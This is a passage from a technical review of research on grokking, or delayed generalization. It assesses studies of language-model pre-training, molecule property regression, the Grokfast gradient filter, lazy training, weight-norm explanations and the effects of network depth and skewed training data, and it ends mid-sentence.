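All these delays on reviews depended on enlarged weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues ran the closest later test on real text in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web pages, without deliberately enlarging the weights. The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters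 and were trained for 2,000 steps.

Such training has no labeled examples to memorize, so Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute from pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". They counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so chance is again 50%. Pairs stood in for the training set if the key phrase from either sentence ("the mushroom went" or "the mushroom gone") appeared word for word in the web text used for training. The remaining pairs stood in for the test set.

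They measured the lag between the two groups reaching 80% accuracy. They chose 80% because it is well above chance and the models could reach it within 2,000 steps. In the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained three times, five grammatical patterns showed lags of 100 to 900 steps, and a sixth showed none. When they divided the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes, they rarely got lags as long. The difference in log probability between the two sentences of a pair generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not an artifact of scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

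Muckatira and colleagues call this an analogue of grokking, but it falls short of the usual definition. The first group had to reach only 80% accuracy rather than near-perfect accuracy, and the loss on the web text was still falling smoothly, so the model had not finished fitting its training data. The researchers also started with 67 patterns and kept only these six, after excluding those that the model learned too early or never learned well, among others.

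Word frequency offers a simpler explanation for the lag. Phrases that occur in the web text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn to handle grammar correctly with common words before rare ones. Random groups of equal size don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words. A better control would be to match the two groups for word frequency and check whether the lag remains.

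## Predicting a property of small molecules

Liu and colleagues also reported grokking in a network that predicts a property of small molecules. Unlike the networks for digits and reviews, it outputs a quantity rather than a class, and it generalized late without weight decay.

### The dataset and the network

The molecules come from QM9, a standard benchmark in chemistry. *Gaussian Moments as Physically Inspired Molecular Descriptors* (2021) counts 133,885 organic molecules in it, each with up to nine atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine, plus hydrogen. Chemists computed the molecules' listed properties instead of measuring them. They used density functional theory, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes as a computationally demanding quantum mechanical simulation. QM9 is therefore a borderline natural dataset, since a rule generates the answers. But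 the rule is so complicated that, as with digits, nobody knows what circuit a small network should learn.

The network predicts isotropic polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons, averaged over all directions. Larger molecules usually have more electrons to shift, so a network can roughly estimate polarizability from size alone.

A graph convolutional network represents a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as lines between them. Each atom starts with a short list of numbers describing it, such as which element it is. In each convolutional layer, the network combines each atom's list with those of its neighbors and transforms the result using a small set of weights shared by all atoms. After one layer, an atom's list reflects the atoms it is bonded to, and after two layers it also reflects atoms two bonds away. The network then averages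 the lists over the whole molecule and turns the average into a single number. The order of the atoms in the file doesn't affect the prediction.

### A delay without weight decay

Liu and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on 200 molecules, using squared-error loss and the Adam optimizer. They multiplied the starting weights by α = 3 and set weight decay to zero. The test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000. With the standard starting weights (α = 1), the loss had no such late drop.

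The factor α applies once per layer, so the α of 3 used here can scale the output as much as the 9 used for digits. Lee and colleagues, who later reran the experiment, used a network with six linear layers in sequence. Tripling the weights in all six multiplies the output by about 3⁶ = 729, the same factor that α = 9 gives in the three-layer digit network.

The missing weight decay matters because the explanation for digits relied on it to shrink the weights once the gradient had nearly vanished. Without weight decay, the delay formula gives an infinite delay. The LU mechanism could still apply if the gradient of the training loss reduced the weight norm. Otherwise, something else must have ended the delay.

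One possibility is that the gradient never reached zero. Training rarely brings a squared error to exactly zero, and the small errors that remain keep changing the weights. Levi and colleagues show that this can be enough for grokking in their linear model, even without weight decay. The training inputs vary little in some directions by chance, so errors in those directions add little to the training loss and training corrects them slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the test loss stays high for longer.

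The size of the effect depends on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1, the late test loss is about 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss, and for a very strict accuracy cut-off the delay is

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for r = 0.1 and about 56,000 for r = 0.9, so a shortage of data can cause a very long delay by itself. It doesn't explain why α mattered on QM9, however. In the simplest version of the linear model, tripling the starting weights multiplies both losses by five and leaves this formula unchanged.

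Kumar and colleagues' explanation does cover α. They trained a two-layer network to predict the square of one combination of its inputs, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network started out fitting a linear function to the training data, and the test loss rose. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to align with that combination, and the test loss fell. The weight norm increased during training, so shrinking weights can't have caused the improvement. On their account, large starting weights delay generalization by making the network slower to change its internal features.

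Adam is another possible explanation for the delay. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Thilak and colleagues that instabilities in optimizers like Adam can act as a hidden form of regularization. Kumar and colleagues showed that a delay can occur without Adam, but the molecule run used it. Repeating that run with plain gradient descent and recording the norm would narrow down the explanations considerably.

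### Judging a delay in a regression task

Regression, or predicting a quantity, has no chance level like the 10% accuracy for digits or 50% for reviews. The nearest substitute is the loss from predicting the average polarizability for every molecule, which is roughly the variance of the true values. With enlarged weights, the test loss may start far above this level, so the network's predictions could still be poor even after the loss falls steeply. The training loss can also keep falling indefinitely, so it is unclear when a regression network has fitted its training set.

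An error cut-off, as in Liu and colleagues' student and teacher experiment, turns regression into something like classification. In Levi and colleagues' linear model, the effect on the curve is easy to calculate. If L is the loss and ε the cut-off for the squared error, then

accuracy = erf(√(ε/2L))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of half a bell curve's cumulative total. Suppose the loss falls tenfold every 1,000 steps:

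| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 100ε | 10ε | ε | ε/10 |
| Accuracy | 8% | 25% | 68% | 99.8% |

The loss shrinks at the same rate throughout, but most of the gain in accuracy comes in the last 2,000 steps, so a small lag in the test loss can look like grokking.

Kumar and colleagues found this problem in the student-teacher task itself. They plotted one run with several cut-offs, and the run appeared to grok with some but not others. The test loss had followed the training loss throughout.

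This objection doesn't apply directly to the molecules, because Liu and colleagues reported a late fall in the test loss itself, which Kumar and colleagues consider the stronger kind of evidence. One could time such a fall without choosing a cut-off by adapting a method from *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, in which Miller and colleagues fit the same type of S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy and compare the halfway points.

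Even when generalization in a regression task is truly delayed, the delay need not involve a network learning better features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, report grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the value for a new input from the known values of similar inputs. They suggest grokking may occur in any model whose fitting procedure balances error against complexity.

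### Speeding up generalization with Grokfast

Lee and colleagues reran the molecule experiment to test Grokfast, the method they also applied to film reviews. They treat each weight's gradient as a signal that changes from step to step. They hypothesize that the quickly changing part of this signal leads to overfitting and the slowly changing part to generalization, so strengthening the slow part should make the network generalize sooner.

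The main version adds two operations to each training step:

1. Compute the gradient g for the current batch, as usual.
2. Update a running average m of past gradients: the new m is β times the old m plus (1 − β) times g.
3. Add λ times m to g.
4. Give the result to the ordinary optimizer, which updates the weights.

The setting β determines how far back the average reaches, and λ determines its weight. With β = 0.98 and λ = 2, the method triples a gradient that is 1 at every step, because the average is also 1. It changes a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1 by only about 2%, because the average is close to zero.

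An earlier version stores the last 100 gradients and adds a multiple of their plain average. It needs far more memory and makes each step take 2.4 times as long. Lee and colleagues prove that filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the weight updates for simple optimizers such as gradient descent with momentum. The proof doesn't cover Adam or AdamW, which they used in the experiments. Those optimizers adjust each step to the recent size of the gradient, so tripling a perfectly steady gradient would hardly change the step. With them, filtering changes the balance between the gradient's steady and fluctuating parts.

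For QM9, Lee and colleagues took the first 100 molecules and split them at random into 50 for training and 50 for validation. QM9 lists its molecules roughly by size, starting with methane, ammonia and water, so these are among the smallest. They again used α = 3 and trained for 50,000 steps. Their results on all four tasks, with the weight decay in the accelerated runs, were:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Grokfast | Weight decay with Grokfast |
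|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97 | Steps to 95% validation accuracy | 39,890 | 910 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | Steps to a validation threshold | 44,022 | 2,001 | 2 |
| IMDb | Best validation accuracy | 84% | 90% | 10 |
| QM9 | Lowest validation loss | 0.00659 | 0.00348 | 0.01 |

Only the first two rows measure speed, with reductions of about 44 and 22 times. Lee and colleagues report that the validation loss on QM9 fell faster and further, but the QM9 figures compare the lowest loss each run reached. That loss nearly halved, though with 50 validation molecules a few bad predictions can dominate a squared error. The MNIST threshold is also unclear, because the table of results gives it as 95% but the two runs ended at 89.8% and 91.2%.

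### How much of the speed-up comes from weight decay

As with the film reviews, Lee and colleagues' published commands for the other tasks set weight decay explicitly only for the accelerated runs. On MNIST, this could explain the whole speed-up. With α = 8, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, the delay formula gives about 1,000 steps without any gradient filter. The filter in that run used λ = 0.1, which strengthens a steady gradient by only 10%. The formula may not hold at such a high weight decay, since the inverse law on digits failed above about 1, but weight decay is still a much likelier cause of the 22-fold speed-up than the filter.

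Grokfast also had limited benefits on digits in a later test. *GrokAlign* (2025) proposes a rival method that controls how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. The paper compares the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy, using Liu and colleagues' MNIST set-up and ten random starts. Grokfast helped less than the rival method with squared error and didn't help at all with cross-entropy.

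Modular arithmetic provides better evidence that the filter works by itself. Using the version that stores 100 gradients, without weight decay, Lee and colleagues cut the 39,890 steps to 2,940, a 13.6-fold reduction. Switching on the filter only after the network had fitted its training set cut them to 1,920. Keeping the filter on from the start and adding a weight decay of 0.01 cut them to 790, which is the source of the paper's headline 50-fold figure.

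That figure depends on a slow baseline. The online post *a simple method for accelerating grokking* points out that the ordinary run had no weight decay, and that the post's own baseline with weight decay generalized in about 2,000 steps. Compared with that, 790 steps would be only about 2.5 times faster. The comparison is loose because the set-ups differ, and Lee and colleagues report that weight decay without the filter made their training unstable.

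Grokfast also needs different settings for different tasks. Lee and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 on MNIST to 2 on IMDb. *NeuralGrok* (2025) reports that training with Lee and colleagues' recommended settings was unstable on five arithmetic tasks and failed on the hardest one. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), adding Grokfast at its standard strength to training with a modified loss prevented all ten runs from generalizing. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten runs generalized, but no faster than without Grokfast.

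### Whether a shared speed-up implies a shared cause

If one fixed intervention shortened the delay by a similar factor on molecules, digits, reviews and arithmetic, that would be some evidence that the delays had the same cause. Lee and colleagues' results don't provide this evidence, because they changed the filter and weight decay between tasks and measured a delay on only two of them.

Even a cleaner result might have a simpler explanation, because a method that speeds up slow learning in general will shorten delays with quite different causes. Levi and colleagues' linear model is a useful test case because it has no internal features to improve. If it were trained by plain gradient descent on the full training set, its gradients would change very slowly late in training. Grokfast with λ = 2 would then act much like tripling the learning rate and cut the delay to about a third. *Egalitarian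 Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a similar reason to expect a general effect. It speeds up grokking by making training progress equally fast in all directions, and finds that this also weakens the rapidly changing parts of the gradient, much as Grokfast does.

A useful control would apply the same filter, with weight decay unchanged, to networks with standard starting weights. If those networks also learned faster by the same factor, we would learn little about grokking from the speed-up. If the filter shortened only the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, the case for a common cause would be stronger.

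The accelerated network may also reach a different solution. In modular multiplication, Lee and colleagues measured how far each network's weights had moved from their starting values by the time it generalized. The ordinary network's weights had moved about 16 times as far as the accelerated one's, although both networks had similar final accuracy. Earlier, when the networks had fitted the training set, the accelerated network's weights had moved about eight times as far as the ordinary one's. Even on this single task, Grokfast therefore changed the path the weights took as well as the speed of training.

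## Whether shrinking weights cause the delay on digits

Liu and colleagues' sweep linked the delay on digits to weight decay but didn't establish that the weight norm itself had to fall. To separate the two, some later researchers removed the delay without changing the initial norm, and others made the norm rise and checked whether the network still generalized late. The main rival explanation is that large initial weights keep a network from changing its internal features.

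### Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel

When a network's weights change only slightly, its output changes roughly in proportion. If w0 stands for the starting weights and w for the current ones, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + g(x) · (w − w0)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output at the start of training, meaning how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls the right-hand side the linearized model. Training is lazy if this approximation stays accurate throughout, so that the network fits its data with g(x) as a fixed set of features, and rich if the weights move far enough to change g(x).

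A toy network with two layers that share a single weight, w, shows what makes training lazy. Its output is s × w² × x, where s is the output scale, normally 1. Suppose x is 1 and training has to raise the output by 1. Starting from w = 1, the weight must grow to 1.414, and the gradient, 2 × s × w, grows by 41%. A larger output scale, a larger starting weight or smaller labels (which require a smaller change in the output) each cut this to 0.5%:

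| Set-up | Output scale s | Starting weight | Required change in output | Final weight | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 41% |
| Larger output scale | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| Larger starting weight | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.5% |
| Smaller labels | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

In the last three rows, a tiny relative change in the weight is enough to fit the data, so the gradient barely changes. Kumar and colleagues list the same three ways to produce lazy training and a fourth, making the network very wide. In the two-layer networks they trained, the relative change in the weights depended on α² × s. That product is 100 for both the larger output scale and the larger starting weight in the table.

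With squared error, training the linearized model amounts to a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

If two images have similar gradients, a training step that raises the score for one also raises it for the other. The starting weights are random, so these similarities don't depend on the labels. If images of different digits have similar gradients, a lazy network can fit its training images and still do badly on new ones.

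Kumar and colleagues expect grokking when three conditions hold. The initial kernel must match the labels poorly, training must start in the lazy regime, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together. They tested the first condition on random inputs, using the kernel's eigenvectors as labels, ordered from the best match to the worst. With the first eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized.

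### Changing the output scale instead of the weights

If large weights delay generalization by making training lazy, lowering the output scale s should undo their effect. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Liu and colleagues' MNIST task by varying only s and leaving the initial weight norm unchanged. The delay shrank continuously as they lowered s and was gone at s = 0.0001.

They found the same pattern in the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which groks without enlarged weights. The delay vanished at an output scale of s = 0.15. Changing s could also offset a change in weight decay. With s = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the delay was long. Raising weight decay to 5 removed it, and then raising s to 1.4 brought it back. The output scale changes the delay in the same direction on digits and in arithmetic, which is some evidence of a shared cause.

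The transformer also complicates the explanation, because it grokked even though its loss soon departed from that of its linearized version. Kumar and colleagues attribute this departure to weight decay and describe the switch from lazy to rich training as a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalization. Work from 2026 also counts against a strict switch. The output scale can evidently control the delay even in a network that is not lazy for most of that delay.

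On digits, lowering s also shrinks the large random scores that enlarged weights give to new images. At α = 9 and s = 0.0001, a starting score of 22 would become about 0.002, too small to matter. So the delay might disappear because the random scores do, rather than because the network changes its features sooner. Kumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the starting output from the network's output when s is large. Comparing the delay at α = 9 and s = 1 with and without this subtraction would show how much the random scores contribute.

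*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) tested the lazy-training account by speeding up the lazy phase. In a linearized network, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, λ. Only a few eigenvalues are large, so most parts of the error shrink slowly. The Levenberg–Marquardt method rescales each training step so that the rate becomes λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a small constant. For eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, the error shrinks 10,000 times faster along the first eigenvector than along the second under ordinary gradient descent, but only about twice as fast under Levenberg–Marquardt with μ = 0.01.

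On 1,000 digits with α = 8, this method shortened the delay but gave lower final test accuracy than AdamW. When Jiang and colleagues used it for 2,000 steps and then switched to AdamW, the network recovered the lost accuracy. They regard the shorter delays as strong evidence for the transition from lazy to rich training. The results fit that account, but a speed-up this general, like Grokfast's, could also shorten delays that involve no change of features.

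### Late generalization while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, challenged the weight-norm account more directly. Golechha kept Liu and colleagues' set-up, with α = 8 and a weight decay of 0.01, and added a term that rewards larger weights:

new loss = ordinary loss − δ × (sum of all squared weights)

A manual search led to δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. With this setting, the norm kept rising, and test accuracy still improved long after the network had fitted its training images.

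The added term can outweigh weight decay under AdamW, even though in plain gradient descent its push on each weight would be 25 million times smaller than that of weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, and applies weight decay separately. If the gradient of the ordinary loss has nearly vanished, this division can magnify the term's outward push to about four times the inward pull of weight decay. The weights would then grow by about 0.003% per step, enough to quadruple their norm in about 46,000 steps if nothing opposed the growth. The term would therefore take effect mainly during the delay, which is the right time for this test.

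How strongly the ordinary loss opposes such growth depends on its form, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text describes the loss as cross-entropy, but the table of settings lists squared error. With squared error, growing weights push the training scores away from their targets of 0 and 1, which raises the loss, whereas with cross-entropy, larger scores for images the network already classifies correctly lower the loss further.

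In either case, the run refutes the claim that a network with enlarged weights can generalize only once its norm has fallen. It doesn't support Golechha's broader conclusion that large initial weights and weight decay are not the cause of grokking, because the run used both. It also doesn't settle whether the falling norm caused the late improvement in the original runs, which could have had a different cause.

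Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result without the added term. In their MNIST runs with α = 8 and squared error, the weight norm grew, fell or stayed about the same depending on the optimizer, but test accuracy rose late in every case. Five more random seeds gave nearly the same curves. Chou and colleagues also conclude, from the runs by Golechha and by Kumar and colleagues, that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

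With cross-entropy loss, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. They repeated Liu and colleagues' run with 200 images and α = 100, and the training loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. After that, only weight decay changed the weights. Test accuracy stayed near 55% and later jumped to about 75%, and the results were similar for every optimizer. They attribute the jump entirely to the falling weight norm, but they could not reproduce it with larger training sets.

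Weight decay must have started that late improvement, but shrinking the weights can't fully explain it. Uniform shrinkage rescales all ten scores equally, so the highest score stays highest and no prediction changes. For accuracy to improve, the weights must also change direction, which they presumably do because shrinkage ends the rounding problem and restores the gradient.

### Golechha's alternative measures and the effect of dropout

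Golechha proposed three measures to replace the norm as a sign of approaching generalization:

- Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's activations that fall below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training images.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ |w| log |w|, summed over the weights of a layer.
- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output changes when a random 10% of a layer's weights become zero. It converts the scores into probabilities before and after the change, and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) over the images.

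Activation sparsity levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise. Weight entropy stayed flat while the network was overfitted and fell sharply as it generalized. Both patterns appeared whether the weight norm was falling or rising. Golechha argues that the three measures track generalization better than the norm does.

The entropy result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure depends on the size of the weights. −|w| log |w| grows with |w| up to about 0.37 and shrinks beyond that. At α = 8, a typical weight in this network starts near 0.2. If it shrinks, as in the ordinary run, its contribution to the entropy falls. In the modified run, the norm appears to have reached several hundred, judging from the plot. A norm of 400 would put a typical weight near 0.9, where its contribution is also much lower than at the start. The entropy could therefore have fallen in both runs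 just because the weights changed size.

When Golechha added dropout at a rate of 0.3 to each linear layer, the delay disappeared. This fits the measure of circuit complexity, since dropout trains a network to work with parts missing. But dropout generally reduces overfitting, so most explanations of the delay would predict the same result.

The weight norm in the dropout run appears to have stayed fairly close to its enlarged starting value, whereas in the ordinary run it fell by more than half. If so, a network can generalize promptly at a norm well above the standard one, so large weights alone do not guarantee a delay.

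### Low and high frequencies

*A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (Zhou, Zhang and Xu, 2024) attributes the delay to the order in which a network learns patterns of different frequencies. A pattern's frequency is how rapidly the correct answer changes as the input moves in some direction. Networks with ordinary starting weights tend to learn low frequencies first. Grokking can then occur if a small training set makes the wrong frequency look useful.

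Zhou and colleagues first showed this with a network that learns sin 6x from 65 unevenly spaced points. They placed some of these points where sin x and sin 6x nearly coincide. The network first learned something close to sin x, which reduced the training loss but raised the test loss, and only later learned sin 6x. With 65 evenly spaced points or 1,000 uneven ones, the delay disappeared. A network also learned misleading low frequencies first in a parity task, where the answer is the product of ten numbers, each 1 or −1.

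On digits, they argue, the mismatch is reversed. Low frequencies dominate in image classification, so a network with standard weights learns useful patterns from the start. With α = 8, the network's initial output varies far too strongly, so it no longer learns low frequencies first. By epoch 2,668, its output matched the frequencies in the 1,000 training images but not those in the full dataset. By epoch 99,383, it fitted both much better, and test accuracy had risen.

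If Zhou and colleagues are right, enlarged weights on digits and misleading samples in the parity task produce the same curve for opposite reasons. But the evidence on digits is mostly descriptive. They measured frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most, although each image has 784 pixels. Their comparison of α = 8 with α = 1 also changed the optimizer, from Adam to plain stochastic gradient descent with a higher learning rate.

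Their run, like the molecule run, used no weight decay, yet the network generalized late. Grokking on digits therefore does not require explicit weight decay, although the gradient of the loss might still have shrunk the weights.

### Regularizers other than the Euclidean norm

Weight decay favors solutions with a small Euclidean norm, but other penalties favor different kinds of solution. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied two of them in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many weights to zero. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of each weight matrix and favors matrices whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

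They prove that, under certain conditions, training with a weak penalty has two phases. The network first fits its data while staying near its starting point, and then moves towards the solution that the penalty favors. The second phase takes a number of steps proportional to

1 / (ηβ)

where η is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If the favored solution also generalizes, the result is grokking.

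This is the same inverse law that Liu and colleagues found for weight decay on digits. It holds for a wide class of penalties, so their result is weak evidence that the Euclidean norm is special. In modular addition, both alternatives to weight decay produced a delay that grew as the penalty or the learning rate shrank. With the L1 penalty, the network generalized while its Euclidean norm increased. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues report that a two-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images responded similarly to the L1 penalty, the nuclear norm and weight decay.

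The favored solution does not always generalize. In one of their tasks, a linear model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With the L1 penalty, the model first fitted the measurements and found the right numbers much later. With large starting values and weight decay alone, the error also dropped abruptly, but the model settled on a wrong answer. These results don't rule out weight decay as the cause of the delay in Liu and colleagues' runs, but they show that a small Euclidean norm helps only when it happens to coincide with a good solution.

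### How a defender of the weight-norm account could answer

Kumar and colleagues' output-scale experiment refutes a critical norm that stays fixed whatever the output scale, but it doesn't distinguish lazy training from a critical norm that changes with that scale. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the scores grow in proportion to the output scale s times the cube of the weight norm. Lowering s to 0.0001 therefore raises the norm needed to produce scores near 1 by a factor of about 21.5, the cube root of 10,000. If the critical norm was about 12, it becomes about 260, well above the starting norm of 105 that α = 9 gives. The network would no longer start with oversized weights, so the LU mechanism, too, predicts no delay.

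A defender could also object to comparing the final norm with the starting one. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a two-weight model that learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1, and within about 10 steps they reach about 0 and 2, where the model fits the example. Weight decay then moves them to 1 and 1 over a few hundred steps, and the model adds other numbers correctly only when they get there. The norm rises from 1.41 to 2 and falls back to 1.41, so comparing the start with the finish would miss the decline that ended the delay.

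This objection doesn't apply to runs in which the norm never declines. Golechha's run on digits is one example. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes others in modular arithmetic, where networks trained without weight decay generalized while their norm kept rising. These runs show that grokking doesn't always require the norm to fall.

A more flexible defense is that the weight norm controls how quickly the network generalizes, without having to reach a critical value. When Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed, the network generalized at every level they tested, but the median time rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the norm at which it usually generalizes to 27,925 steps at 1.3 times. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

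*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes such effects to the size of each update relative to the weights, since the same update changes small weights proportionally more. In its experiments, networks generalized quickly even when the researchers periodically restored the weights' original norm, as long as the updates were large enough. Truong and colleagues reply that in their runs, multiplying the learning rate by eight only about halved the time to generalize, whereas multiplying the norm by about 1.5 made that time 19 times as long. Relative update size alone doesn't explain that difference.

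Truong and colleagues' law can't apply unchanged to digits. By their fit, raising the held norm by an amount equal to its normal level at generalization multiplies the time to generalize by about 1,800. Golechha's network started at about eight times the standard norm, and its norm kept growing, yet it generalized within 100,000 steps. In Truong and colleagues' runs, the growth in this time flattens at the highest norms, but those were only 1.3 times the normal level. Holding a digit network at several fixed norms, with the output scale unchanged, would show whether the norm still controls how fast the network generalizes.

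## Deeper networks, shifted data and much longer training on digits

Most digit experiments with enlarged starting weights use a three-layer network, a random sample of images and about 100,000 steps. Some researchers kept the enlarged weights but changed the network's depth, the mix of training data or the length of the run. These changes affected when the network generalized and whether it continued to, so the size of the starting weights is not the only influence. But none of these researchers report a digit run with standard weights, so their work doesn't show that grokking would occur on digits without enlarged weights.

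### Networks with up to twelve layers

Fan and colleagues trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, each 400 units wide, on up to 7,000 digits with α = 8. On 5,000 images, both training and test accuracy rose later in the deeper networks, and grokking was most severe with 12 layers. They conclude that deeper networks are more prone to grokking, though they judge this from the curves rather than from delays at stated thresholds.

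On 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalized without a clear delay. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, test accuracy rose in two stages, first along with training accuracy and again after training accuracy had levelled off. Only the second rise fits the definition of grokking. Both rises came later in the 12-layer network than in the 8-layer one, and its test accuracy was lower after the first rise.

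Depth is hard to separate from output size in these runs, because α multiplies the output once per layer. PyTorch's default weights shrink the signal to about 0.41 times its size in each ReLU layer, so with α = 8 it grows about 3.3-fold per layer, or roughly 110-fold over four layers and 1.5 million-fold over twelve. A deeper network therefore starts with much larger random scores, which could lengthen the delay even if depth itself had no effect. A better test of depth would lower the output scale s so that all three networks start with equally large scores.

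In other settings, more depth doesn't always mean more grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, on addition modulo 97, plain four-layer networks failed to generalize, while eight-layer residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, generalized late. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues found that a shallow linear model can't recover a mostly-zero list of numbers without a penalty on the weights, but that adding layers can remove the need for the penalty.

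Fan and colleagues also varied weight decay. With 2,000 images, the network failed to generalize at a weight decay of 0.005, generalized late at 0.01 and improved in two stages at 0.05. With 5,000 images, it generalized without a delay at 0.005 despite its large starting weights, as Golechha's network with dropout did. The delay formula for enlarged weights gives about 416,000 steps for this case, but it is only a rough guide because of how Adam applies weight decay.

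### The rank of internal features

A layer with 400 units produces 400 activations for each image, but these may not vary independently. If the units formed 200 pairs, and the two units in each pair always moved together, the activations' rank, or the number of directions in which they vary, would be 200. Fan and colleagues estimate the rank by computing the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure the variation in each direction, and counting those above a small threshold.

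In the 12-layer network trained on the smaller sets, the ranks began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise. When the network was trained on 7,000 images, the ranks fell from the start, rose during the first improvement in test accuracy and fell again during the second.

Feature rank therefore distinguishes runs whose weight norms followed nearly the same curve. But it changed at about the same time as test accuracy, so it is more useful for detecting a change under way than for predicting one. A falling rank is also not a reliable sign of generalization, since the first improvement on 7,000 images came with a rising rank. And because the threshold is relative, the count can fall when one direction grows very large, even if the variation in the others stays the same.

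Fan and colleagues suggest that deeper networks grok more because more of their later layers compress the features. They count a layer as compressing if its rank is below 300. On 5,000 images, the 4-, 8- and 12-layer networks had one, three and six such layers, which matches the order of how severely they grokked. On 7,000 images, the 4- and 12-layer networks still had one and six, but their learning curves were different. The number of compressing layers therefore can't explain the delay without also considering the amount of data.

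### Training sets with rare subclasses

In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to a mismatch between the training and test data. Suppose a training set has 990 plain sevens and 10 with a crossbar, while the test set has equal numbers of each. A network can memorize the 10 crossed sevens individually. After that, they add almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to teach the network what crossed sevens have in common, and test accuracy stays low until it learns this.

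Carvalho and colleagues describe a way to create this mismatch in MNIST without sorting images by hand. They train a separate classifier on MNIST and use its internal features to cluster the images of each digit. They then change the proportions of the clusters in the training set, which still contains all ten digits. They say the experiment supports their account but report no accuracy figures for it, so the evidence comes from two artificial datasets.

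The first has four classes with two subclasses each, and the centers of all eight subclasses are equally far apart. In each class, one subclass is rare, with only f times as many training examples as the other. With 4,000 training examples and f = 0.01, each rare subclass has 10 examples and each common one has 990. With no training examples of the rare subclasses (f = 0), test accuracy stayed at a plateau. With a few examples of each, the network generalized, but late. This delay occurred even with 4,000 or 5,000 training examples, whereas grokking faded at larger training set sizes when the subclasses were balanced.

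The 40 rare examples make up 1% of the training set, so a network could reach 99% training accuracy while misclassifying all of them, and the delay would then be only the time it took to fit them. Carvalho and colleagues say that the network classified the rare examples correctly, which counts against this explanation. On a balanced test set, a network that had learned only the common subclasses and guessed on the rest would score 62.5%, so test accuracy is already well above chance during part of the delay.

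In the second dataset, each of the four classes has ten subclasses that lie closer to one another than to those of other classes. The network generalized late even when some subclasses were missing from the training set, presumably because it could treat an unfamiliar example like its neighbors. If handwritten digits have a similar structure, removing one way of writing the digit 7 from the training set might delay generalization without preventing it.

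Carvalho and colleagues conclude that a shift in the data can induce grokking by itself, and that small training sets do so only by creating such a shift. The first claim is too strong. All their runs used enlarged weights (α = 8), so they show that the data can determine whether such a network generalizes late, but not that the enlarged weights are unnecessary. The second claim uses "shift" loosely, since a small random sample comes from the same distribution as the test set and differs from it only by chance. Such chance differences can still matter, as they do in Levi and colleagues' linear model.

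### Labels that the initial features fit poorly

Carvalho and colleagues change which inputs a network sees, whereas Kumar and colleagues keep the inputs and change the labels in their eigenvector experiment. Kumar and colleagues arrange the initial neural tangent kernel's values for all pairs of inputs in a matrix, K. Each eigenvector of K has one entry per input, and they use these entries as the labels.

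This gives precise control over how well the labels suit the initial features. Kumar and colleagues measure the fit as

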